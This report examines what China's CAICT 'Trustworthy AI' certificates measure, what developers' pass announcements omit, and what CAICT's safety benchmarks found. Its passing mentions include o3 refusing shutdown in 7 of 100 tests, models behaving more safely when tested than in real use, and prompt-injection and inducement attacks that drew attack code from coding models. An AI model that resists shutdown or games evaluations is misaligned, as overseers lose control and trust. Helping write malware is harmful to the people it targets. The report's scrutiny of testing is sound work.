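# Chinese Developers' Results in CAICT's "Trustworthy AI" Assessments of Large Models

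## Who runs the programme and what a pass certifies

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a Chinese state research institute that studies telecommunications and digital technology, drafts technical standards and tests products against them. Products that pass its artificial intelligence tests receive certificates under the label 可信AI ("Trustworthy AI" or "Trusted AI"). The tests cover large models, the broadly trained systems behind chatbots and image generators, as well as the platforms and services that companies build around them. Developers such as 360, Alibaba Cloud, SenseTime and Huawei Cloud have advertised their passes. Whether a pass is a finding about safety, as the word "trustworthy" may suggest, depends on what CAICT tested.

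CAICT is a research institution directly under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) (TechNode, 2023) and often represents the ministry's position (MacroPolo, 2021). It has a leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body through which companies join standards work and tests. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* says this role probably gives CAICT a high degree of influence over the industry. The paper surveys government-linked Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes. It lists CAICT among the most promising counterparts and suggests evaluations as the topic to discuss with it.

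CAICT was using the word "trustworthy" before it began testing large models. The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which CAICT produced with JD Explore Academy, a research arm of the online retailer JD.com, names stability, explainability and fairness as the core concerns. As background, its preface quotes Xi Jinping's 2018 remarks on the security, reliability and controllability of AI, and cites the G20's 2019 AI principles. MacroPolo pointed out at the time that the term had no widely agreed definition. Most efforts under the name focused on whether a system does what its makers intend, which can cover both a service staying online and a model refusing to help someone commit a poisoning.

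Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both safety and security, so an *anquan* item on a certificate could concern either. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeff Ding's translation newsletter, renders the word as "safety/security" for that reason. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of China's national standard for generative AI services, it becomes "cybersecurity" in one half of the title and "safety" in the other. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report on the governance of AI *anquan*, uses the word in both senses. It discusses a network port that the software tool Ollama leaves open without any login, and an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests.

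### From draft standard to certificate

A Trustworthy AI assessment is a conformance verification (标准符合性验证), a check of whether a product meets the items listed in a written standard. A pass therefore shows, at most, that the product meets those items. CAICT writes the standard together with companies. SenseTime's *A First in China* reports that more than 60 organisations developed the standard for assessing multimodal models, which handle images, sound and video as well as text.

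Developers then sign up through CAICT's public calls for participants, which are short. In a typical call from 2026, for AI platforms in marketing and customer service, CAICT named the standard, listed the areas to be examined (including platform architecture, contact-centre functions and data security), and gave a registration code to scan and a deadline of 30 June. It did not state a fee or a pass mark. A separate CAICT unit, CTTL Terminal Labs, issued this call without the Trustworthy AI label. The same unit has its own certificate for large models, which it gave to the car website Autohome, according to CAICT's *CTTL issued the first LLM capability evaluation certificate for automotive service platform*. A model certified by CAICT has therefore not necessarily passed a Trustworthy AI assessment.

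The testing itself is the least documented stage. What reaches the public is a list of headings. TechNode gave ten for the 2023 assessment of "trustworthy" basic capabilities, which 360 was the first to pass:

- generation and creation
- multi-turn dialogue
- coding
- logic and reasoning
- knowledge-based question answering
- reading comprehension
- text classification
- translation
- text rewriting
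- producing images from text

None of the ten concerns harmful output, privacy or resistance to attack. The multimodal assessment has over 30 indicators in four modules (core capabilities, comprehension, generation and specialised testing), which also describe ability. An assessment from April 2026 comes closer to control and compliance. It covers "skills", the packaged functions that an AI agent can call to do a task. According to GMT8 Press' *China Information and Communications Research Institute initiates the first batch* (2026), it has 15 indicators and more than 70 sub-items under "trustworthy execution", "controllable invocation" and "reliable compliance".

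Some assessments award a simple pass, and others award a level. The top grade in the multimodal assessment is Level 4+, but SenseTime did not explain how a 4+ differs from a 4 or how many lower grades there are.

The last step is publicity, much of which comes from the developers, whose pass announcements reproduce the certificate or the grade. CAICT also publishes some results. According to ChinAI, companies register for the 2026 safety assessments, CAICT tests their models in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results. Ding added that CAICT had anonymised most of the results in its earlier safety reporting.

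CAICT's calls and the developers' announcements omit the test questions, the fee, the certificate's period of validity and the number of products that failed. They also omit the pass marks, apart from the three performance figures in the token assessment described below. CAICT has a good reason to keep the questions private, since developers could train their models on a published test, but that reason does not apply to the other items. The number of failures would be especially useful because it would help show how far a pass distinguishes a product from others that applied.

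### Huawei Cloud's token certificate

The fullest public account of a recent assessment concerns token services. A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. Models read and write in tokens, and providers who sell access to a model usually bill by them. On 16 June 2026 CAICT held a seminar on token services in Beijing and awarded its first certificates for them. One went to Huawei Cloud's Model as a Service, as the news portal China.com (中华网) reported in *华为云MaaS获信通院高质量Token服务首批认证* (2026). The certificate is based on a written standard whose title translates as "Capability requirements for the quality of AI token services", as the financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported in *华为云通过中国信通院“可信AI-Token服务质量评估* (2026).

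The assessment has six modules and 24 core indicators. The modules cover the model service's capabilities, performance, trustworthiness, operations and maintenance, user experience, and metering and billing. Only the performance module has published thresholds. The service must generate at least 55 tokens a second, deliver the first token within 0.9 seconds of the request, and complete at least 99.9% of calls. A service that only just meets these thresholds would take about 21 seconds to finish a 1,100-token answer and would fail about a thousand of every million calls.

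These figures are useful to a buyer, but 中华网 did not report which model CAICT used, how long the prompts were, how busy the servers were, or whether the figures are averages or minimums. A small model on idle servers exceeds 55 tokens a second far more easily than a very large one at the busiest hour. CAICT calls the mark 攀登基线, roughly "climbing baseline", which suggests there are other levels, but the published accounts describe none.

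The certificate also applies to a delivery service rather than a model. Huawei Cloud's platform hosts models from other developers, including DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. An answer that arrives at 60 tokens a second meets the performance baseline whether or not it is harmful.

The trustworthiness module is the only part of the assessment whose name suggests safety, but neither account lists its indicators. 第一财经 reported that Huawei Cloud met the requirements in all six areas, but gave no scores. The module's name could refer, for example, to protecting customers' data, checking that the service runs the model it advertises, or filtering dangerous requests. CAICT's other assessments don't clarify this because the meaning of "trustworthy" varies between them. For agent skills, "trustworthy execution" includes whether a function works and whether its execution is reproducible.

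The 中华网 article, which carries a disclaimer that it is for reference only, ends by claiming that the assessment verified Huawei Cloud's leading position in performance, trustworthiness and operations. A pass shows only that Huawei Cloud met a minimum threshold, and ranking it against the other applicants would require their scores.

A second product that CAICT launched at the same seminar may provide better evidence of speed and reliability. *全国首个Token服务性能监测平台发布* (经济参考报 [Economic Information Daily], 2026) describes a monitoring platform that measures more than a hundred models on over 30 Chinese and foreign services, several times a day and from several places. Unlike a certificate, these measurements will show whether a service slows down after it has been assessed. The indicators named in the article are again success rate, output speed and delay to the first token.

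### Companies on both sides of the test

At the seminar, CAICT, Huawei Cloud and other companies also began preparing to set up an AIIA working group on token services. Huawei Cloud therefore joined its examiner in organising the field on the day it received its certificate. CAICT normally works with industry in this way. TechNode reported in 2023 that CAICT's large model working group had vice-chairs from iFlytek, Huawei and Baidu, which all develop large models, and from the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

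SenseTime has a different kind of tie to CAICT. It co-wrote *大模型可信赖研究报告* (2023), a study of trustworthiness in large models, with CAICT's Cloud Computing and Big Data Institute. Ant, Alibaba and Baidu were among the contributors. The study sorts risks by whether they arise in the software framework, data, model or generated content, and sets reliability, robustness, security, fairness, accountability and explainability as goals. It carries CAICT's name on the cover and includes an appendix in which the four companies present their own safety products as model cases. In the appendix, SenseTime claims that its detector for forged images beats comparable products by more than 20% on new composite forgeries.

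CAICT's Institute of Artificial Intelligence later ran the multimodal assessment in which SenseTime took the top grade. A different institute had co-written the study. No published evidence shows a company influencing its own result. But CAICT's calls and the companies' announcements contain no rule on who scores a product, or on whether staff who draft standards with a developer may test that developer's model, so outsiders have to trust that the two roles are kept separate.

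There is still a good case for drafting standards with industry. Engineers who run these services know where they break, and a standard that no company can apply is of little use. ChinAI listed CAICT's work with AIIA as one reason CAICT's safety benchmark had been updated more regularly than two other Chinese safety evaluations. The practice is not unique to China. CAICT's governance report cites the Frontier Model Forum, through which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI build a shared library of technical evaluations and benchmarks. In the same report, CAICT argues that sound safety evaluation of large models needs industry, and complains that companies have contributed too little.

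The argument is strongest for definitions and methods. Someone has to decide when timing starts for a "first token", and Huawei's engineers are as good a choice as any. The argument is weaker for pass marks, because every drafter with a product to sell benefits from a pass mark that the product already meets. Cooperation has also not yet produced the measuring tools it is meant to produce. In 2023 SenseTime and CAICT acknowledged that standards for testing large models were scarce and that effective tools and methods were lacking. In January 2026 CAICT still found no authoritative, unified system for testing model safety, and wrote that the results of different institutions were hard to compare. CAICT is itself a tester, so its view of the state of testing deserves more weight than any press release.

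Some of CAICT's drafts later gain official status. In August 2026, MIIT's Announcement No. 18 approved a series of industry standards for large model platforms whose drafting CAICT had led, according to the business newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻, *中国信通院牵头的大模型平台系列行业标准发布*, 2026). They cover data processing, model training, inference (running a trained model), and the scheduling and maintenance of computing resources. The announcement set 1 November 2026 as the effective date for four of them. Approving a standard does not mean that the ministry guarantees the products CAICT later tests against it. These standards also deal with how platforms are engineered rather than how the models running on them behave. Trustworthiness standards are still being written. In March 2026, CAICT was seeking organisations to help write a specification of trustworthy capabilities for "Claw" assistant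 agents, according to a headline in the same newspaper.

### Two approvals that are easily mistaken for it

In 2023 the China Electronics Standardization Institute, another institute under MIIT, ran a "large model standard compliance assessment", which models from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and 360 passed. The Decoder's article *China releases first four politically approved language models* describes a framework of indicators for the generality, intelligence and safety of models across text, speech and images, intended to promote the industry and create a directory of compliant products. The headline suggests political vetting, and the article also mentions the Communist Party's demand that generative AI reflect "core values of socialism", but that demand is a condition on public services, not the stated purpose of the test. The assessment is easy to confuse with CAICT's because both institutes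 belong to the same ministry and 360 holds passes from both.

Permission to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public comes from a different authority, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and by a different route. 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide by Guangzhou's industry bureau, sets out three procedures:

- **Algorithm filing** is compulsory for companies that use recommendation algorithms to provide online information services. Where a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must file within ten working days of launch. The main documents include a self-assessment of the algorithm's safety.
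- **Large model filing** applies to generative AI services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. The provider must carry out a safety assessment, and the application passes from the provincial cyberspace office to the national one, which publishes the filing number.
- **Registration** is for services of the same kind that call a model which another company has already filed.

By January 2026 Beijing alone had more than 200 filed models, or 30% of the national total, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), which implies about 700 nationwide. The national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI services is also part of this regulatory system. CSET's translators doubted that the authorities could enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese developers compete so hard and replace their models so quickly. CAICT's assessments,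 by contrast, are voluntary, and the Guangzhou guide does not list a Trustworthy AI certificate among the main documents for an algorithm filing.

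## What developers announced and what the announcements leave out

Companies usually announce a pass on a news page that opens with the certificate or grade and then describes the product. Before relying on such an announcement, a reader would want to know which version CAICT tested, on what tasks, what score counted as a pass, which products failed, and whether anyone outside CAICT could repeat the check. Few of these questions have public answers for the passes publicised by 360, Alibaba Cloud and SenseTime.

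### 360's language model, June 2023

Qihoo 360, which sells security software and a web browser, had its language model 360GPT-S2-V8 pass CAICT's assessment of "trustworthy" basic capabilities on 12 June 2023. According to TechNode, it was the first Chinese model to do so. The name identifies a particular build, a detail that Alibaba Cloud and SenseTime did not give for their models. 360 has had more than three years to replace that build, and the 2023 result does not apply to a successor.

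None of the ten criteria tests safety, although a buyer who knows 360 as a security company could easily assume that one does. One criterion is generating images from text, which is odd for a language model. 360 may have connected a separate image generator for the test, in which case CAICT assessed more than the language model.

TechNode gave neither a pass mark nor a score. It is therefore unclear whether a model had to meet a minimum on each criterion or could pass on its average, with strong translation making up for weak coding. The number of applicants is also unknown, so 360 may have outperformed many other applicants or simply applied first. Outsiders could test a 360 model themselves, but to check the original result they would need CAICT's questions and marking rules, as well as the 2023 version of the model.

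### Alibaba Cloud's coding assistant, 2024

Tongyi Lingma is an assistant that completes, explains and repairs code inside a programmer's editor. CAICT gave it Level 4+ twice in 2024, in June as a code model and in August as a coding tool. Alibaba Cloud's *Recognition and awards* (2025) lists both grades alongside a prize from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and a placement by the research firm Gartner.

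Alibaba Cloud gave no version number for either grade. In Alibaba Cloud Native's *Inside Alibaba Cloud’s Tongyi Lingma*, an interview about the June result, the product lead described a model built on Alibaba's Tongyi foundation model and mentioned two upgrades, codeqwen1.5 for writing code and qwen2 for answering questions. The 4+ grade could apply to either one or to both working together.

The content of the tests is better documented. For the June grade CAICT ran thousands of test cases against more than 100 criteria, in three dimensions:

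- **General ability** included converting, inspecting, repairing and optimising code.
- **Specialised use** included websites, databases and embedded software, the code inside devices.
- **Maturity** included the model's stability, how easily Alibaba Cloud can maintain it, and its "robust data compliance framework".

The August assessment had 201 requirements, grouped under 5 core features and 15 sub-features.

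Data compliance is the closest thing to a safety item in either result, but Alibaba Cloud did not explain what the framework covers. Judging by its name, it concerns the lawful handling of data, not whether the assistant writes insecure code or helps someone write malware. CAICT has tested coding models for such risks separately.

Alibaba Cloud published no marks for either assessment. The product lead said the June test had revealed many things to improve but did not name them. A model can therefore earn the top grade with known weaknesses, and outsiders cannot judge whether these weaknesses are trivial. Alibaba Cloud called Lingma "one of the first" to reach the grade and placed it among the top scorers, so other products probably reached it too. The company did not name any that scored lower.

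Outsiders can test Lingma more easily than 360's old model because Lingma is a public product, with over 3.5 million downloads at the time of the interview. Anyone can run it on a public set of coding problems. The results would show how well it codes today, but not whether it deserved a 4+ in June 2024. According to Alibaba's own figure in the interview, Lingma also raises companies' overall productivity by 10% to 15%, but the interview does not connect this figure to CAICT's test.

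### SenseTime's multimodal model, 2025

In January 2025, CAICT launched its multimodal assessment and SenseTime released the SenseNova Unified Large Model. Later that year, SenseTime announced that the model was the first in China to reach Level 4+. CAICT had tested it against the jointly drafted standard *Technical Requirements and Evaluation Methods for Multimodal Foundation Models*.

SenseTime did not give the version number of the model that CAICT graded. It also promoted SenseNova V6, an April release that can analyse videos of up to ten minutes and hold spoken conversations about visual input, so a reader could easily assume that V6 received the grade. If CAICT tested the January release, the assessment did not cover the abilities that take up much of the announcement.

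SenseTime said its model performed outstandingly at combining text, images and sound and at converting one into another. It also praised the model's coverage of industries and its ease of use. It did not publish a score for any indicator or the threshold for the grade. Judging by their names, only one of the standard's four modules, "specialised testing", might cover safety, and SenseTime did not describe what that module contains. It also did not name any other entrant, so it is unclear how many rivals the model outscored.

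Anyone who obtains the written standard could build a similar test, but reproducing the grade would also require CAICT's test items and the version of the model that was tested. SenseTime concluded that the rating builds "a strong foundation for the trusted development of AI", although it had not published any safety results.

### A new category, a new first

Each of the three products was described as a "first" or "one of the first". Such titles are common because CAICT keeps opening new categories. Its 2026 call for AI platforms in marketing and customer service invited organisations to join the "first batch of assessments", and every company that passes in that round can advertise that it did. The call was open to sellers of call-centre software and to organisations that had built such a platform for their own industry. When CAICT's CTTL unit issued the first certificate for car-platform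 models, to Autohome, CAICT promised to keep launching evaluation programmes.

One product can receive several of these titles. China Telecom's cloud unit, Tianyi Cloud, sells Xirang, an "all-in-one machine", which is a server with large models already installed. On 30 March 2025, the company announced in *引领人工智能时代* (天翼云, 2025) that Xirang had passed three CAICT tests and that Tianyi Cloud was in the first batch of cloud providers to do so. The tests covered lightweight all-in-one machines, enterprise machines for training and running models, and integrated computing packages for large models. These categories overlap so much that the same machine qualified for all three. Tianyi Cloud then promoted a DeepSeek edition of Xirang without stating whether CAICT had tested it.

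Developers can also claim a first more easily by describing their product narrowly. SenseTime's *SenseCore Awarded Industry’s First 5A Native AI Cloud Platform Certification* claims a first among "native AI cloud platforms", so other kinds of platform could have earned the same grade earlier. SenseTime did publish some measurements this time. The platform ran a training job across 64 processors of mixed types, with an "effective training duration ratio" of 99.46%. If that is the share of running time spent on training, a 30-day job would lose about four hours.

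In 2026, developers announced new firsts for AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by operating other software. CITIC aiBank's agent platform, Orange, was the only product in the first batch to pass one item on governing enterprise agents, according to 中金在线's *从“会回答”走向“会执行”，中信百信银行Orange智能体平台构建企业级安全底座* (2026). This may mean that every rival failed the item or that there was no rival. In October, three years after 360's first national first, its Tulongfeng system became the first in China to pass a new assessment of agents that find software vulnerabilities, according to 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026).

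Two other agent passes do concern safety directly. In June, the security company Qingteng's WorkClaw passed a special test of agents' built-in security. 新浪科技's *青藤WorkClaw通过信通院智能体内生安全专项测评* (2026) cited worries about carelessly stored model keys and leaks of sensitive data as background to the pass. In July, Unisound's Shouya Claw passed in the first batch of an assessment of the safety capabilities of enterprise agents. 千龙网's *中国信通院首批智能体评估成果发布* (2026), a reposted article that reads like company publicity, says the agent has a full audit trail and a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can affect. It gives no scores and does not say whether CAICT tried to break out of the sandbox. It also counts the pass as one of three "results", alongside the registration of a document-checking application and Unisound's membership of an open-source community, though membership is not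 a test result.

Write-ups of the results can also add claims about safety. In March 2026, China Unicom's Yuanjing platform (v2.0), on which companies train and run models, received the top "advanced" grade for service maturity. *联通“元景MaaS平台”获“先进级”认证* (崔, 2026) lists the six dimensions of the test: data development, model management, training, inference, application development and service management. It then concludes that the test verified the product's safety, although safety is not one of the six. Yuanjing does include security functions, but their presence is weaker evidence than a test of them would be.

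The table lists a sample of eleven of these passes in date order, including Huawei Cloud's token certificate, which 证券时报 (Securities Times) reported in June 2026. It excludes the 2023 passes by Baidu and Tencent that The Decoder reported, because a different institute awarded them.

| Date | Developer, product and version | Assessment and grade | What CAICT measured | Safety item named | Source |
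|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2023 | 360, 360GPT-S2-V8 | "Trustworthy" basic capabilities: pass | Ten abilities, including dialogue, coding and translation | None | TechNode |
| 26 June 2024 | Alibaba Cloud, Tongyi Lingma code model, no version | Trusted AI code model: 4+ | Over 100 criteria for coding ability, uses and maturity | Data compliance | Alibaba Cloud Native; Alibaba Cloud |
| August 2024 | Alibaba Cloud, Lingma coding tool, no version | Trustworthy AI coding tool: 4+ | 201 requirements for features and code quality | None | Alibaba Cloud |
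| 30 March 2025 (announced) | Tianyi Cloud, Xirang machine, no version | Three tests of computing equipment: pass | Deployment, functions and performance | None | 天翼云 |
| 2025, April or later | SenseTime, SenseNova Unified Large Model, no version | Trusted AI multimodal model: 4+ | Over 30 indicators in four modules | None | SenseTime |
| Late 2025 | SenseTime, SenseCore, no version | Computing platform services: 5A | Operating, scheduling and monitoring computing power | None | SenseTime |
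| March 2026 | China Unicom, Yuanjing v2.0 | Service maturity: "advanced" | Six stages of building and running models | None | 崔 |
| June 2026 | Qingteng, WorkClaw | Agents' built-in security: pass | Security of the agent | The whole test | 新浪科技 |
| June 2026 | Huawei Cloud, Model as a Service | Trustworthy AI token service quality: pass | Six areas, including speed and billing | "Trustworthiness", contents unpublished | 证券时报 |
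| July 2026 | Unisound, Shouya Claw | Safety capability of enterprise agents: pass | Safety capabilities of the agent | The whole test | 千龙网 |
| October 2026 | 360, Tulongfeng | Vulnerability-finding agents: pass | Range of targets, task complexity, automation, accuracy | None | 人民邮电报 |

Five of the eleven results come from assessments with "trustworthy" or "trusted" in the title, and all five assessments mainly measure ability or service quality. The two that deal with safety throughout have neither word in their titles. A reader who used the Trustworthy AI label to find safety evidence would therefore pick the wrong certificates.

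Tulongfeng concerns security, and its four dimensions measure how well the agent finds flaws in other software. That skill is as valuable to an attacker as to a defender, so a strong result gives little indication of whether the agent is safe to deploy. A test of the agent's own safety would have to check, for instance, whether it stays within the systems it has permission to probe.

### The case for the certificates

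Most of these companies claimed that their products code well, understand images or deliver a reliable service, not that they are safe. A certificate can support such claims. Tianyi Cloud said two of its three tests help customers choose equipment. A firm that wants a coding assistant learns something from CAICT's check of 201 requirements, particularly if its only other source of information is the vendor's demonstration. On this reading, a certificate for coding ability need not cover safety, and only the "Trustworthy AI" label suggests that it does.

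That defence is fair for the 360, Lingma and SenseNova results, but not for the Yuanjing article, which drew a conclusion about safety from a test of service maturity. It also leaves the label "trustworthy" unexplained. CAICT chose the word, and developers repeat it in their publicity.

The missing details also matter to ordinary buyers. Two coding assistants rated 4+ may differ widely, and without a version number, a buyer in 2026 cannot tell whether the product on sale is the one CAICT graded in 2024.

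### Why companies want a pass

Certificates matter most where customers cannot judge quality for themselves, as in generative engine optimisation (GEO), the business of getting chatbots to mention and cite a client's brand. In March 2026 a consumer-rights programme on state television exposed GEO firms that "poisoned" AI systems, and in April the internet regulator made data poisoning a target of a national campaign. In October CAICT gave the GEO service of a Guangdong company, Hanzhi, "excellent", the highest of three grades. 新华网's *翰智GEO获评信通院生成式引擎（GEO）能力完备性测评“卓越级* (2026) presented the grade as a firmer basis of trust for serving large corporate groups. Hanzhi's service is not a model, and CAICT tested it under a different scheme, but a model developer could make the same sales argument.

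CAICT has also helped to make that argument for safety. In June 2026 the news site Xinhuanet, CAICT and other organisations published a guide to grading the safety of assistant agents. According to 新华网's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026), the guide treats safety as a core asset for winning users' trust and standing out from competitors, rather than as a cost. Such competition could do real good if the grades reflect how safe the agents are. Unlike the Level 4+ announcements, the guide describes its levels, which range from basic compliance at L1 to withstanding advanced, persistent attackers at L5. Its methods include penetration testing, in which testers attack the system.

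Companies that plan to go public have another reason to collect good results. In June 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange issued a guideline for large model companies that want to list on its STAR Market, a board for technology firms, before they have substantial revenue. The exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* lists four requirements: clear technological advantages, phased achievements, approval from the relevant authorities and large market potential. Under Article 4 of the Chinese text, a company has to argue that its technology leads the industry, and its evidence should include its rankings over the past year in mainstream Chinese and foreign evaluations of large models.

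Article 4 does not name CAICT, and a pass is not a ranking. But a claim to be "first in China" at the top grade sounds like a ranking, and a company could try to use it as one. Article 12 requires the sponsoring institutions to check that the grounds for such claims are true and objective, which would be difficult for a grade with no published scores. Article 4 also lists robustness and safety separately from rankings, so a company that cites a high placing still has to address safety separately. The one-year window favours recent results, so a company preparing to list has reason to enter new assessments as CAICT opens them. These rules cannot explain the passes that developers advertised before June 2026.

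## What CAICT's own safety tests found

CAICT also runs tests that are mainly about safety. The longest-running is the AI Safety Benchmark, which it launched with AIIA in April 2024 and has since updated about once a quarter. The results include failure rates and risk ratings, many of them poor. They are more informative about how Chinese models respond to misuse than the pass announcements are, but CAICT has usually not disclosed which model each figure belongs to.

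### From red lines to hallucination

More than 30 companies, research institutes and universities helped CAICT build the benchmark. By January 2026 it contained over a million test items and more than 80 templates for attacking a model, according to CAICT's 2026 report on the AI industry, *人工智能产业发展研究报告*. CAICT sorts the items under "bottom lines and red lines", data security and social ethics.

The "red lines" mostly concern compliance. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research organisation Concordia AI, CAICT has observed that Chinese safety evaluations focus on domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones give more weight to frontier risks and malicious intentions. A good score may therefore partly reflect how well a model follows Chinese content rules.

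Jeff Ding covered the opening round in *First results from CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark* (2024). The round's topics included "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", as he recalled a year later in ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. The first topic has also been translated as "appeals for rights", which suggests a concern about models claiming a status for themselves rather than seeking control. CAICT looked for such appeals in the model's answers, which is a narrow test because a model can write that it wants no power and still misuse the access a company gives it.

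In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT attacked nine multimodal models, including DeepSeek-VL-Chat, and seven language models. One method was prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text a model reads. CAICT did not publicly attribute the scores to companies. It later reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model, released in 2025, rose by 200% under "inducement attacks". Harmful output therefore tripled, but without the starting rate, this could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

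The next round, which CAICT published on 8 May 2025, covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to present false statements as fact. All fifteen models hallucinated more than 10% of the time, and their rates varied widely, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT put the rate for multimodal models above 30%. CAICT's governance report distinguishes answers that contradict known facts from answers that contradict what the user wrote, and recommends checking the first kind against reference sources and the second against the conversation.

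Hallucination is a safety problem as well as a quality problem when people act on a model's answers. CAICT gives the example of medicine, where wrong advice can endanger a patient. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also links a model's safety to its accuracy, and presents a set of short factual questions on safety topics. A model's hallucination rate on a test depends heavily on how hard the questions are, so a 10% rate does not mean that one in ten everyday answers is false.

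After the hallucination round, Ding concluded that the benchmark's scope was shrinking. He retracted that conclusion in ChinAI in March 2026 because he had missed a detailed set of tests on coding models.

### Fifteen coding models, July 2025

Those tests covered fifteen open-source models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four GLM models from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT released the ratings in July 2025 and the full results that November in a report on AI safety.

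CAICT built the test by combining code fragments from real open-source projects with known ways of attacking a model. The test had more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages, 14 basic functions and 13 attack methods. The items tested whether a model would malfunction, for example by writing faulty code for an honest user, and whether it would help a dishonest user write malware.

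The models failed most clearly when testers described what they wanted in ordinary language. AI Safety in China reported that non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried three times would have about a 70% chance of getting working code. The models refused less than 40% of more advanced prompt attacks.

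The models did somewhat better when testers asked them to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, resisting 53.7% of the time. They also made errors when explaining code, but CAICT considered that task less open to misuse.

CAICT then placed each model in one of four risk classes. One model received the best rating, "controllable risk". Three were low risk, nine medium and two high, and CAICT rated the group overall as medium risk. In its industry report, CAICT explained that its risk levels for particular uses take into account hallucination and the actual harm a model could do in those uses.

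ChinAI reported the two high-risk models' results test by test. The weak point of the group as a whole was refusal, because the models could write attack code and too often agreed to do so. A model in the bottom class presumably did worse than average on the same tasks.

Only four of the fifteen models did better than medium, so at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models must have been rated medium or worse. A year earlier, in June 2024, CAICT had given Alibaba's coding assistant Tongyi Lingma its top grade for code models, Level 4+.

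The two results are compatible because the 2024 assessment measured how well a model wrote, repaired and converted code, while the 2025 test measured how often a model used those skills for harm. Coding ability can even make a safety result worse, since attack code has to work to do damage. A model that codes poorly and complies with every malicious request may do less damage than one that codes well and complies with a third of them.

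This does not show that Lingma was unsafe. The two results are thirteen months apart, and Alibaba had linked the 2024 grade to codeqwen1.5 and qwen2, older models that may not have been among the nine. Lingma is also a finished product, and a developer can add filters to a model to block dangerous requests. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* makes this distinction by testing "AI systems", which may include such filters as well as the model. For open-source models, however, the result without filters also matters, because anyone can download and run them that way.

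The better ratings may also overstate how safe the models are. CAICT's governance report cites research in which models behaved more safely in tests than in real use, particularly reasoning models with 32 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A model that recognises CAICT's questions as a test could therefore receive a lower risk rating than it deserves.

### DeepSeek R1's reasoning

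CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group jointly tested the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. ChinAI reported that they found sensitive categories in 6% of the model's reasoning processes and called this a new type of content risk. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss harmful material in the earlier steps.

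The 6% figure is hard to interpret as a measure of danger because "sensitive" can cover politically sensitive statements as well as instructions for causing harm. Ant also develops large models, including the trillion-parameter Ling-1T, so it was helping to test a competitor. That is a reason to want to see the test questions, though it does not make the figure wrong.

CAICT's November report also describes a weakness that researchers at Peking University found in R1. A short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree, a standard data structure, made the model reason without stopping. Random characters had the same effect. This is a problem of security more than of safety, because an attacker could use such prompts to waste a provider's computing power, but the model would write nothing harmful.

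### Results without names

Most of these results are hard to use because CAICT doesn't name the models. A company choosing a coding model gains little from learning that two out of fifteen are high risk if it doesn't know which two. The R1 test is an exception because CAICT named the model.

Anonymity also distorts the public record. Developers publicise the CAICT certificates they earn, but most of the bad results are anonymous. Someone searching for a particular developer would therefore find its top grades but usually not its failures.

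The best argument for anonymity is that it keeps companies taking part. CAICT relies on AIIA's members to help build the benchmark, and they might stop helping if it embarrassed them. The history of other Chinese safety benchmarks gives this some support. When Ding checked in 2025, CAICT was still publishing every quarter, but the group behind SuperCLUE-Safety had not added new models to it since January 2024, and the page for Flames, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, had not changed since December 2023. Those benchmarks may have lapsed for other reasons, though, such as a lack of money or staff.

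The defence is also much weaker for open-source models, because CAICT could download all fifteen coding models and test them without asking anyone. Other organisations already publish results for named Chinese models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported scores from a Stanford safety benchmark with a maximum score of 1. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored 0.79, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air 0.55 and DeepSeek's R1 0.48. American models ranged from 0.93 for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 0.40 for xAI's Grok-4. These models are now old, but a buyer in 2025 could have used the scores to compare them.

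CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has also published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It found the model significantly less capable than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test. CAISI can name Chinese developers more easily than CAICT can because it has no working relationship with them to protect.

Other testers have sometimes withheld names. MLCommons, an industry consortium, anonymised the scores in a Chinese-language demonstration of its safety benchmark because the benchmark was still under development. That reason will no longer apply once the benchmark is ready. CAICT could also make anonymity temporary by giving developers a few months to fix a model before naming it. Security researchers commonly handle software flaws this way, and CAICT already runs a database of AI vulnerabilities with a procedure for reporting them.

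Named results would also help outsiders check for favouritism. *Chinese SafetyQA* has twelve authors, nine from Alibaba and two from CAICT. It appeared at a conference that opened in July 2025, the same month CAICT rated Alibaba's coding models. The ratings show no obvious sign of leniency, since most of Alibaba's Qwen models did no better than medium. But outsiders can check this only because the developers' names and the number of models from each are public.

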